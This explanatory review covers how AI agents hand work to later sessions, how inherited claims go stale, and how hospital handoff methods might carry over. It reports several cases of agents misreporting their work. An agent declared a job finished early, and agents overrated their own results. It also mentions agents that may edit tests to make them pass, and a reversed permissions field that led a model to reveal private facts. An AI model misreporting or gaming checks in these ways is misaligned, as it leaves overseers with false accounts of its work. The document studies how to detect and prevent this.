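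Unstructured summaries can also overstate what the predecessor knew. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write compaction summaries for 200 tasks that an agent had previously solved three times out of three. Working from the summaries, the agent solved 56.7% of the tasks on average. When a summary left out progress, the agent tended to repeat work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent was more likely to stop early with a wrong answer. The test was hard because the summaries were about a tenth of the original length and the agent had no more steps than the successful run had needed.

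### Comparing the formats

| Study | Structured note or prose? | Full record or note? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KC and Budathoki | No clear difference | Full record solves 1 to 6 points more | The first prompt is about nine times as long with the full record |
| Li and colleagues | Structured note better, with GPT-5.4 | Full record passes 2 to 11 points more | Notes and transcripts had equal length |
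| Ganz and colleagues | Prose only | Little difference in most pairings | With Claude and a stronger successor, the full record costs twice as much |
| Wang and colleagues | Template equal or better, schema mixed | Not compared | GPT-5-mini's schema notes were twice as long as its template notes |

Structure helped most in HSC-Bench, where the successor had to report many separate details that a form can list, and least in *Handoff Debt*, where the successor had to repair a program and could read the code itself. Chen and colleagues found a related difference between coding and web research. Three quarters of the way through coding tasks, an agent with the edited files but no history still solved 72% of them, and a summary raised this to 86%. In web research, the findings exist only in the history, so after compaction the agent depends on the summary for them. The success rate fell from 53%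 when compaction came early to 35% when it came late.

The full record usually gives the best results when the models are of similar strength, and it doesn't always use more tokens. In *Handoff Debt*, the median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the full trace and about 10,000 with either note, but the successor needed fewer steps with the trace. Over the whole task, Devstral read 1.66 million tokens with the trace and 2.30 million with a note, Gemma read about the same amount either way, and only Qwen read more with the trace. These totals exclude the tokens used to write the notes. The traces came from tasks that would take a person at most four hours, and a full record of several days' work may not fit in the context window.

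A short template with headings and a link to the full log seems like a sensible default for most developers. A strict schema makes notes longer and, on this evidence, doesn't preserve conditions any better.

### What this means for stale claims

In all four studies, the successor took over immediately, before the notes could go out of date, so none of them tested how well the notes work once they are stale.

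HSC-Bench does include facts that the user openly changes, such as the target region for a project. Models left the old values out of their reports about 97% of the time, with or without a structured note. Running totals were harder, and the structured note lowered accuracy on them from 75% to 68%. These cases are easier than the upgraded library because the user announces the change. Li and colleagues point out that a false record of completed work could make a later model skip necessary work, but they leave testing this to others.

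KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the note as historical evidence and verify it, so we can't tell how much the instruction helped. When they read individual runs, they found that some successors still trusted the predecessor's interpretation and continued an unproductive approach instead of rechecking the code.

*Facts Without Rules* comes closest to testing a planted false entry. Wang and colleagues reversed the meaning of the field that listed permitted audiences, and GPT-5-mini went from revealing no private facts to revealing them in 44 of 48 outputs. A field that agents obey can therefore do a lot of harm when it is wrong. But the successors had nothing to check this permission against, whereas an agent that inherits the claim "payment tests pass" can run the tests.

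Nakayashiki's experiments did use stale claims, but only in one-line memories, and they didn't compare formats. Date labels didn't materially change what the agents checked, which is a reason to doubt that more fields alone would get the next agent to rerun the payment tests.

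## How can agents re-check inherited claims at a reasonable cost?

Session 3 should rerun the payment tests, since that would take only a few minutes. It can't recheck everything in its notes, because a project may have hundreds of status claims after a week of work, and checking some of them means phoning a supplier and waiting a day for an answer. Some developers run a short test at the start of each session, or pay for a second agent that looks for errors. Neither method identifies the claims that a particular change has put in doubt, which is the hard part of the payment example.

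### A list that starts out failing

A harness is the software around a model that starts its sessions and gives it tools and instructions. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes one for building web apps over many sessions. Anthropic's engineers had seen Claude Opus 4.5 try to build a whole app at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so that in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that much of the app was finished and declare the whole job done.

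In the new harness, the first session writes a setup script, a progress file and a list of every feature the finished app needs. For a copy of Anthropic's chat site, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry has a description, the steps for testing it and a flag called "passes", which starts as false. Later sessions work on one feature at a time and may change only the flag. Anthropic staff said at the AI Engineer conference that they stored the list as JSON, a format with named fields, because their models were less likely to overwrite it.

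If every flag starts as false, forgetting to update one after building a feature is fairly harmless. The next session wastes some time testing something that works, whereas a line forgotten in ordinary notes can hide a fault.

A flag can still go stale because it has no version number. When session 2 upgrades the rounding library, the payment flag stays set to true. The list keeps the test steps, though, so session 3 can at least repeat the test.

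Testing 200 features at a minute each would take over three hours. Each session therefore runs only a smoke test, a quick pass through the app's basic functions, before it builds anything new. The test comes first because new code can hide an existing failure, according to a guide to harnesses from JR Academy, a training company. In the online shop, the smoke test might buy one item. That would catch a dead checkout page but could easily miss a rounding error that affects only some prices. Adding three randomly chosen features wouldn't help much, because the chance of including a particular broken one among the 200 is only 1.5%.

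Anthropic's evidence for this design is its engineers' experience building apps with it. They don't report how often sessions inherited a false flag, with or without the smoke test.

### Paying for a second opinion

The follow-up post, Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), adds a separate tester. A planner agent writes the specification, a generator builds the app, and an evaluator clicks through the running app as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing what "done" means. For one stage, which included a level editor for games, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator sent the work back if any area, such as functionality or code quality, got a low grade, so "level editor finished" meant that another agent had tested it against the agreed criteria.

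Anthropic compared this system with a single agent on the same request, a program for making retro video games. The full system's games responded to the controls and the single agent's didn't, but the full system cost over 20 times as much. Each was run only once, and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

The faults the evaluator found are better evidence. In a later run, which took about four hours and $124 to build a music program, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. A session that inherited the claim "recording finished" would have had little reason to test the button.

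A separate evaluator was less necessary with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic concluded that one is worth its cost only on tasks the current model can't do reliably alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that developers' beliefs about what a model can't do also go stale.

Better measurements are rare. Zaninotto (2026) reviewed 246 code repositories and 57 publications for *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* and found about one properly measured result. The same model solved between 68% and 88% of 25 tasks (17 to 22 tasks), depending on which of eight harnesses it ran in. With eight harnesses to compare, chance alone could produce a gap of five tasks.

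The workplace messaging company Slack has used a reviewing agent on a much larger scale. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes teams of agents that investigate security alerts. A Director asks questions, Experts search the logs and cite the tool calls behind their findings, and a Critic reviews those findings. The Critic can open a call, read what it returned and check whether the Expert used the tool properly. It then scores each finding.

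| Critic's label | Evidence for the finding | Share of 170,000 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Several sources, nothing contradicting them | 37.7% |
| Highly plausible | One source backs it up | 25.4% |
| Plausible | Mixed | 11.1% |
| Speculative | Poor | 10.4% |
| Misguided | None, or the Expert misread it | 15.4% |

The next round of agents gets the Director's journal, the scored review and a timeline of credible events, but no message history, so many of the claims they inherit come with a score.

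Slack warns that because the Critic is also a language model, its review may give "a false sense of assurance". The company uses a stronger model for the Critic and tells it to judge only the findings it is given. The Critic must also fit the credible findings into a single timeline. Slack argues that an invented finding can survive this step only if it fits the evidence better than any real observation it competes with. That seems too optimistic, because an invented finding may not compete with any real observation. Slack also doesn't report how often the Critic's scores are right, so the table shows only how often the Critic objected, which may differ from how often the Experts were wrong.

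The Critic mostly reads existing evidence, which takes less work than producing it again. Anthropic's *Best practices* likewise recommends that developers ask the agent for the test output or a screenshot, since reading that is faster than rerunning the check. Reading existing evidence can expose claims that were false from the start, but not claims that have gone stale.

Agents may also ignore evidence that they could easily open. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested a harness that shortened old material but let the model recover the original. The models rarely did so, and the option didn't make them more accurate. A link to the evidence is more useful if an agent is assigned to follow it, as Slack's Critic is.

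### Marking claims when their evidence changes

If the notes recorded what each claim depends on, software could detect that the library upgrade might affect the payment tests. "Truth maintenance" systems, which date from 1979, stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason no longer held. *PACMI*, published in October 2026, applies this approach to agents' memories, which are written in ordinary language.

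Suppose the shop's memory contains "the shop uses version 4 of the rounding library", "payment tests pass" and "build refunds on top of the payment code". A "supports" link runs from the library version to the test result, and a "used by" link runs from the test result to the refund decision. All three entries start as *active*. Then the agent in session 2 records that it has upgraded the library to version 5.

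1. A language model compares the new record with up to six existing memories and labels each relation, for example as a duplicate, an update, a contradiction or unrelated. Fixed rules then constrain these labels. The new record updates "uses version 4", so that memory becomes *superseded*.
2. A program follows the links from there. "Payment tests pass" relied on the old version, so it becomes *needs verification*. The decision to build refunds used that claim, so it becomes *historical only*. A memory that no link reaches stays active, even if it is about a similar subject. If two paths give a memory different labels, the one further from active wins.
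3. When the agent searches its memory, the program adjusts each result's score, from +0.12 for an active memory down to −0.22 for a superseded one. For questions about the past it favours the old records instead. It never deletes the original text.
4. Before the agent answers, a model checks whether the question assumes something that newer evidence has replaced. If so, it adds the old and the current fact to the agent's instructions.

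In the shop, step 2 matters most. Step 4 might not help, because it looks for superseded memories, and "payment tests pass" is only labeled as needing verification. Session 3 would see that label but would still have to decide to run the tests.

The researchers tested the system on 100 invented cases with six memories each. They asked three questions about each case: one about the present, one that wrongly assumed the old state still held, and one about the past. They compared the system with several others, including their own versions of A-MEM, which links new memories to related older notes, and CUPMEM, the prototype from *STALE*.

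| System | Present | Wrong assumption | Past | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| A-MEM-style | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| CUPMEM-style | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| Ordinary search by meaning | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Rewriting old memories in place | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |

PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers and the A-MEM version made 29, a difference far too large to be chance. The entire difference came from the 100 questions that contained a wrong assumption. Switching off the premise check in step 4 raised errors on those questions from 3 to 50 and lowered overall accuracy to 83%, below A-MEM's. When the researchers switched off the link-following in step 2, errors on all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057).

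So the test gives little evidence that dependency links improve answers, but it was poorly suited to detecting an improvement. The agent could see five of only seven records at a time, so it nearly always saw the new evidence with or without links. Links should matter more in a memory of several hundred notes, but nobody has shown that yet.

The researchers call their benchmark "diagnostic rather than naturalistic", mainly because they supplied the dependency links themselves. The competing methods had no such links, except those A-MEM generates itself. Working out the links from raw notes is an unsolved problem. Every case also used the same two-link chain, each method ran only once, and the same model wrote and graded the answers. In software, some links already exist because a program's files list the libraries they use, but a note about a customer's wishes has no such list.

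The premise check adds one model call per question. In this test, that meant 300 extra calls, or about 12 for each error avoided compared with the A-MEM version. The researchers suggest running the check only when the search returns a memory that is no longer active.

The last row of the table shows that overwriting an old memory with a new value removes the information needed to answer questions about the past. Anthropic's "dreaming" process reduces this risk by writing revised memories to a separate store and leaving the originals unchanged, according to the newsletter kenhuangus.

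### Which claims are worth checking

Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is, and $c$ the cost of checking. Acting without a check loses $pL$ on average. A check that always finds the error costs $c$ and prevents that loss, so the agent should check when

$$pL > c.$$

$L$ includes only what the agent could have avoided by knowing the claim was stale. Someone has to fix the payment code either way, so the repair doesn't count, but the hours spent looking for the bug in the refund code do.

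A check that catches only a fraction $d$ of errors is worth running when $dpL > c$. When an agent can't run every check that passes this test, it should rank claims by $dpL/c$, the expected loss avoided per unit of cost, and start with the highest.

Here are three claims that session 3 might inherit, with invented numbers and checks that always work.

| Inherited claim | How to check | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of check | Loss avoided per dollar |
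|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tests pass | Rerun them | 20% | $200 | $40 | $1 | 40 |
| Nobody has paid out the March refunds yet | Go through the bank records | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | $40 | 10 |
| The payment provider can't split a refund between two cards | Ask its support staff | 10% | $300 | $30 | $60 | 0.5 |

Session 3 should rerun the tests and check the bank records, but it should not ask the provider, because asking would cost more than it saves on average. The refund claim is the least likely to be wrong, but money sent out twice is hard to get back, so checking the bank records is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.2%. Asking the provider would be worthwhile only if the chance of an error were above 20%.

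The ranking can mislead when a few checks take up most of the budget. An agent with exactly $40 to spend would run the tests first and have $39 left, which is too little to check the bank records. It would avoid an expected loss of $40, when checking the bank records instead would have avoided $400. With only a few claims, comparing whole combinations of checks is safer.

The chance of error is the hard number to estimate. Before session 2's upgrade, with nothing relevant changed, the chance that the payment tests had broken might have been 0.2%. The expected loss would then be 40 cents, too little to justify even a one-dollar test run. The upgrade raises the chance of error enough to make the check worthwhile. A claim's age gives a cruder estimate, as the half-life does for printed handoff sheets. A team can also track how often it finds errors when it re-checks each type of claim.

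So a check should run when something changes. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time and wake when an event arrives, such as a message from another program. An upgrade to a shared library could wake an agent to rerun every test that depends on that library.

Cheaper models favour more checking mainly when the possible loss is something other than computing, such as money sent to the wrong people. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. If the cost of a check falls that much and the possible loss stays the same, the break-even chance of error also falls by 78%, say from 5% to 1.1%. But if the loss is mainly wasted agent time, its cost falls too, and the break-even chance hardly changes.

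Developers probably shouldn't leave the ranking to the agent. Nakayashiki's agents made far better decisions when the experimenter redirected one of their checks or gave them a one-sentence rule for choosing.

### When a check misleads

If none of the payment tests uses a price that needs rounding, they can all pass even if the upgrade broke rounding. Suppose the chance of a fault is 20% and the tests catch half of the possible faults. The tests then miss a fault 10% of the time and pass 90% of the time overall, so the chance of a fault after a pass is still about 11%. The tests are worth running at a dollar a run, but "payment tests pass" is weaker support for the refund work than it seems.

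An agent may also have changed the test to make it pass. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, part of a course for developers, recommends that the agent first write a test that reproduces the bug, confirm that it fails for the expected reason, and then fix the code without being able to edit the test. Anthropic calls a pass "proof the bug is gone", which is fair for the case the test covers, though a similar bug could remain in other cases.

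Work that fails a compulsory check can still get through. In Claude Code, a developer can set a script that stops the agent from ending its turn until a check succeeds, but after eight blocked attempts in a row, the software lets the turn end anyway. A finished turn therefore doesn't prove that the check succeeded, so the next agent needs to see the check's result.

A checker built on the same model as the worker may make the same mistake. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, a quarter get past both. If they have the same blind spots, half get past both, and the second review catches nothing new. Using a different model may help, and so may having the checker test the work instead of only reading about it. For example, a checker that presses a record button to see whether it works gets a result that doesn't depend on how convincing the worker's report was.

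The world can also change between the check and the action. An agent might check the bank records at nine, find no March refunds, and send them at ten, although a colleague had already sent them at half past nine. Checking closer to the action shortens this gap, and making the action conditional on nothing having changed closes it. According to AI Learning, Anthropic's memory store does this for notes by rejecting an agent's update if another agent has changed the stored version since the first one read it. A payment system that refuses a second payment with the same reference number gives similar protection.

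Some claims have no source that the agent can easily consult. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator for the music program could test whether the buttons worked but was less useful for judging whether the music sounded good. A note that a customer "would rather have a voucher" may rest on a phone call that nobody recorded. If the decision is important enough, the agent can ask the customer. Otherwise it can limit the loss if the claim is wrong. For example, if it isn't sure that the March refunds are still unpaid and can't see the bank records, it can pay ten small ones, ask those customers whether they have now received the money twice, and hold the rest until they answer.

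## Which hospital practices transfer to agents?

The doctor Doug Fullington (2026), in *Whoever Holds the Context Writes the Note*, argues that clinicians already have the discipline that developers of agents are now reinventing. Fullington, an internist for more than 25 years, compares closing an agent's session without a note to leaving at the end of a shift without signing out. Doctors who use AI tools should therefore ask the model for a handoff note before closing a long session, keep a running record of decisions, and tell the model later how its work turned out. (Fullington part-owns a medical group with a financial interest in Maticinside.ai.)

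The opposing argument relies on the same hospital studies. The hospitals where errors fell under I-PASS had also run workshops, observed doctors handing over patients and campaigned to change habits, and AHRQ treats all of this as part of the intervention. If the training caused most of the drop in errors, developers who copy only the form, which is the easiest part to copy, will miss most of the benefit.

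Fullington reduces twenty years of handoff research to one rule, that whoever has the context should write the note. The rule is sensible, but the I-PASS studies didn't test it, because departing doctors wrote the sign-outs even before the programme began. In the closest test with agents, Ganz and colleagues compared summaries by the outgoing model with summaries by the incoming one, and found only weak support for the rule.

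Whether a practice transfers depends on why it works.

| Practice | Why it probably helps in hospitals | Does that reason hold for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Hurried people forget things, and a heading reminds them | Partly. Models also omit things, but a heading can prompt them to invent an entry |
| Severity first | A night doctor can't watch every patient equally closely | Yes, if the agent can check only some claims |
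| Action list with owners | People leave a task to each other if it has no name on it | Yes, if several agents share the work |
| Contingency plans | The day doctor knows the patient and has time to think | Partly. The predecessor knows more, but the successor can reason just as well |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The sender hears a misunderstanding and corrects it | Usually not, because the sender has stopped running |
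| Independent reconstruction of the list | A second source exposes errors in the first | Yes, and often at much lower cost |
| Dedicated checker | A trained person has a method and enough time | Yes for the method and the time, less so for independence |
| Training with feedback | People get better when someone corrects them | Only if the correction reaches later sessions |

### What goes into the note

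In the experiments described earlier, a fixed format helped agents on some tasks and made no difference on others. Software can refuse to end a session until every field is filled in, but compulsory fields don't guarantee a good note. In April 2023, one New York hospital introduced a mandatory handoff template for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Informal reviews three and six months later found that the notes still varied in completeness and quality, according to *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

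A second model could look for gaps that a compulsory field misses. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) tested this on 5,000 invented SBAR notes. A small clinical model trained for the task classified 76% of the test notes correctly, compared with 49% for a general model given only instructions. Results improved further when the model judged whether an item was required before judging whether it was missing. That order makes sense for agents too, since a blank under "dependencies changed" doesn't matter if the session changed no code. But a language model wrote the notes and their labels, so real notes may be harder.

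Putting severity first carries over well to agents if "severity" means how much depends on a claim and how likely it is to be wrong. Nakayashiki's agents checked the right memory far more often when one sentence told them which kind to prefer. The difficulty is that severity is a judgement. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (Genes, Simon and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote summaries in the I-PASS format for 50 emergency patients. Doctors gave the summaries a median rating of 4 out of 5 and raised safety concerns about 6% of them. Some disagreed with how the model had described a patient's stability, vital signs or tests. A coding agent's version of "stable" might be "safe to build on", and a wrong label would discourage the next agent from making a check it needed.

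An owner's name on a task matters most when several agents work in parallel. Sun and colleagues found that notes leaving an approval for the next agent to sort out led to more forbidden actions than any other rewording they tried. When one agent works alone, the next session owns every task, so a name adds nothing. A condition is more useful, such as "Rerun the payment tests before starting on refunds", because the next session then knows when to do the task.

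Contingency plans need the most adapting. A night doctor benefits from a plan because working one out at 3 am is hard, especially for someone who doesn't know the patient. A successor agent isn't tired and is often the same model as its predecessor, so it can usually make its own plan if it has the facts. But it has no memory outside the note, so the plan should record what the predecessor learned that isn't in the files, including what would make a claim false. If session 1 had written "payment tests pass; rerun them if the rounding library changes", session 2 would have known what its upgrade affected. The handoff experiments described earlier didn't test such lines separately, so this recommendation is a guess based on how the payment error arose.

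### Read-back when the sender has gone

Read-back requires a sender that can still answer, which some agents have. A lead agent can restate a sub-agent's report and ask what it searched before closing the sub-agent, and a developer can start the successor while the predecessor is still running. In either case, the agents can catch a misunderstanding as two doctors would, with a few extra messages.

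Most predecessors have stopped by the time anyone reads their notes. If the developer saved the full transcript, software can load it back into the model and put questions to the old session. This resembles phoning the day doctor at home, but the day doctor remembers things that never reached the chart. The reopened session has only the transcript, and any other model that reads the same transcript has nearly the same information. (One exception is hidden reasoning that the provider stores in a form only its own model can use.)

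Reopening a session is therefore mostly a convenient way to search its log. It can also mislead, because the model starts from a text in which it has already declared the work finished, and agents tend to rate their own work too highly. A program can check whether session 1 ran the bank-transfer tests by searching the log for the command and its output. For broader questions, it is probably better to give a fresh model the log and the claim. Yang and colleagues removed most false claims from work reports this way.

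Neither method can show what happened after the session ended, so only a new test run would reveal that the payment tests now fail.

Hospitals also sometimes have a recording to go back to. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee records the phone calls in which doctors at other hospitals arrange to transfer patients with suspected heart attacks. The doctor who treats the patient on arrival may not have been on the call and can't easily listen to the recording. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarise transcripts of 31 of these calls. Doctors who listened to the recordings rated the summaries 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy.

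The mistakes matter for status claims. Several times, the summary listed a drug as given when the caller had only considered it or had it ready. Two summaries put events in the wrong order, and seven included times that nobody had mentioned on the call. The raters often disagreed, and the study had no human-written summaries for comparison, so the high average is hard to interpret. Wrenn and colleagues suggest adding quotations from the transcript so that a doctor can check the critical points. Quotations from the log would also help a successor agent that inherits "migration finished", since the log may contain only "ready to migrate".

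### Rebuilding the state from two sources

Pharmacy staff find errors in medication lists by checking them against other sources, and agents are better placed to do this. A coding agent can inspect files and rerun a test at any hour, whereas a patient may be asleep or forget which medicines they take. Software can also write part of the handoff note directly from the system, as it did for KC and Budathoki's structured notes.

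Hospitals have made little use of tools that fill in the handover from the patient's record. Agha-Mir-Salim, Alberto and colleagues, in *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 53 studies published up to January 2024. Only five were about such tools. Most of the rest involved electronic checklists, apps or digital versions of existing forms, and none reported a successful clinical use of AI.

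However, logs are incomplete, and workers' reports contain errors. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) drew on the clinical handover literature to build a system that combines logs and reports in four steps.

1. A program turns each log entry into a simple fact, such as "Lily is in Room 1". A language model turns the worker's written report into facts of the same form.
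2. The system compares the two sets. The log may confirm a reported fact, contradict it or have nothing on it. If the two conflict, the system keeps both versions and marks the conflict.
3. It replays later events over earlier facts. Once the log shows that Lily received her medicine, "Lily needs medicine" disappears.
4. A language model writes the handover from what remains.

To test it, the researchers had 13 students play a game on a map resembling a hospital floor. Each had ten minutes to fetch medicines and carry messages for five patients, and a memory puzzle interrupted them in the middle. They then had five minutes to write a report for someone who had never seen the game. The log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, so the students knew things it didn't contain.

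A program estimated how much searching each report would save a successor and how much effort its false statements would waste, both in the same made-up units of effort. No successor actually continued playing from these reports. By this estimate, the students' own reports would have saved a median of 159 units, and the system's 549. The system's reports would also have saved more than reports built from the log alone.

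| What the handover was based on | Median cost of false statements |
|---|---|
| The log, through the system | 0 |
| The log and the student's report, through the system | 46 |
| The student's report as written | 136 |
| The log and the student's report, given straight to the model | 180 |

Most of the false statements that survived in the system's reports came from the students and couldn't be checked against the log. The system tracked which facts rested only on a student's word, but the finished handover didn't label them. Adding those labels would be an obvious improvement. The log-only reports had so few errors partly because the game's log was guaranteed to be correct, which real records are not.

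These results came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. When Bishop and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Terra, giving the model both sources saved more search effort than any other method, without adding false statements. With only 13 games, small differences aren't strong evidence, but a developer using a current model has little reason to expect such a system to make notes more accurate. The better reason to build one is that people can inspect its list of conflicts, whereas a model that receives both sources may resolve a conflict without reporting it.

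The third step removes only the stale claims that someone has anticipated. The researchers wrote a rule that receiving a medicine cancels the need for it. No similar rule would link a library upgrade to the payment tests unless a developer had thought of that link.

Of the clauses the students wrote, 35% were advice or lessons from experience, such as which rooms to try first. The system discarded these because it handles only facts about the current state. A note generated purely from an agent's files would also lack them, so it makes sense for software to record the state and for the agent to add its reasons, warnings and dead ends, marked as unverified.

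### Checkers, and notes that models write in hospitals

A developer can easily give a checker a method and enough time, which doctors taking medication histories usually lack. Independence is harder to provide, because a pharmacist and a doctor have different training, while two sessions of the same model may miss the same errors.

Several hospitals have also tested language models that draft notes for clinicians to check. Errors can then come from both the model's writing and the clinician's checking.

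Hartman and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 2023 model, to write handoff notes for emergency patients. Ordinary software filled in items like test results and medicines. Three emergency physicians then rated the model's notes and the original physician-written notes for 50 patients on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
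| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Rate of incorrectness | 9.6% | 2.0% |

The model's notes rarely contained invented information, and what was invented was mostly harmless. Omissions and faulty reasoning were more worrying. The three physician raters gave the second most serious safety rating to 8.7% of the model's notes for incompleteness and to 7.3% for faulty logic, but to none of the physician-written notes for either problem. They found no life-threatening errors. All three raters had also helped prepare the training data, and some authors were affiliated with a company, Abstractive Health. If anything, these ties would bias the results in the model's favour.

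Automatic scores gave the opposite result, with the model's notes well above the physicians'. Most of these scores measure how closely a note's wording matches a reference, and the references were edited notes like those the model had learned to imitate. Grading agents' handoff notes by their similarity to a reference note could mislead developers in the same way.

In a later comparison, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared one-sentence summaries for 99 emergency visits without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o's summaries scored higher for accuracy than the physician-written ones, 4.18 to 3.40. But the raters could check the summaries only against the old notes that the model had used. The physicians who wrote summaries had also met the patients, so a true detail from those conversations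 could look like a mistake. In early trials, the model also presented events from past visits as part of the current one, so the researchers added examples to its instructions.

The results for longer summaries fall in between. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which covers 100 hospital stays, reviewers liked the physicians' and the model's summaries equally. The model's had more errors, but few of them could do much harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 invented some details and omitted others, and that these errors had a low average potential for harm.

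These models are far less capable than current ones, so the error rates are probably out of date. A more recent ten-week pilot at Stanford used Gemini 2.5 Pro with only 11 physicians. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the pilot's summaries had low potential for harm.

The way people check model-written drafts may change less than the models do. At NYU Langone Health in New York, junior doctors edited drafts of hospital-stay summaries for 100 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that they changed a smaller share of the model's drafts than of the physicians' drafts, but senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as model drafts. William Small, who led the study, attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output.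 The hospital has since linked every fact in a summary to the note it came from.

Three hospitals in Taiwan require nurses to confirm each handover that Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average time per patient fell from roughly four minutes to two. Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the revision rate is a poor substitute because a nurse may revise a correct draft to add something, or confirm a wrong one without reading it closely.

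At each of these hospitals, a clinician was meant to read the draft before relying on it, or was at least comparing it with something. An agent's handoff note may have the same kinds of omissions and the same confident wording, but it usually goes straight to a successor that has never seen the work. A link like the one NYU Langone added would be easy to provide for agents, because their evidence is already in the log, but as with Slack's Critic, something has to follow the link.

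### Training, feedback and accountability

Practice with feedback improves handoffs partly by showing people omissions they hadn't noticed. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* says that doctors often learn to hand over by watching others and get little feedback, so they may never discover what they leave out. The I-PASS programme had senior doctors observe real handoffs for this reason.

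An agent's session can't improve in this way, because what it learns is lost when it ends. Fullington's advice to tell the model how its work turned out helps later sessions only if someone stores the lesson, and a stored lesson can itself be wrong or go stale. The alternatives are to change the standing instructions or retrain the model. Either change reaches all later sessions at once, whereas hospitals have to repeat the workshop for every new group of interns.

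Someone still has to check the notes for errors. A developer could adapt the MARQUIS hospitals' monthly spot checks by drawing twenty status claims from last week's notes, checking each against the log and the current system, and revising the instructions where errors cluster. The senior doctors did something similar with their observation forms. The spot checks would also show whether an instruction had stopped working after a change of model, which Nakayashiki's results suggest can happen.

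Feedback has a counterpart for agents, but the culture of accountability around it is harder to match. A doctor who writes a careless sign-out may have to face the colleague it misled and, in serious cases, an inquiry. Every clinician in the handoff studies worked under that kind of accountability, so the studies can't show how much it helped. It clearly isn't enough by itself, since many drugs were still missing from interns' lists. An agent has no licence or reputation to protect, and training that rewards convincing summaries may make it less careful. The people who run the agent remain responsible, and they can set up the software to require test output before it accepts "tests pass".

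### More handoffs, and always a stranger

The successor agent most resembles a doctor covering another team's patients. Fullington cites a 1994 study of 3,146 hospital admissions in which patients under a covering doctor's care had six times the odds of a potentially preventable adverse event. Patients were not assigned to covering doctors at random, so the figure may overstate the danger. A covering doctor can walk to the bedside or ask a nurse who knows the patient, while a successor agent has only the note and whatever it looks up.

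Handoffs are also more frequent for agents than in hospitals. A patient who stays five days in a hospital with three shifts a day goes through about 14 changes of nurse. An agent whose context fills every half hour would go through nearly 50 compactions a day, not counting reports from sub-agents. If each rewriting had an independent 2% chance of distorting a given claim, 74% of claims would still be intact after 15 rewritings ($0.98^{15} \approx 0.74$), but only 13% after 100.

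Those losses multiply only if each session rewrites what the last one wrote. Hospital staff copy old text forward partly because their software requires a new document each day, but an agent can keep using the same notes. A developer can store each claim once, in its original wording and with a link to its evidence, and let later sessions add to it without rewording it. The claim can still go stale, but the agent would read the same words in session 100 as in session 2.
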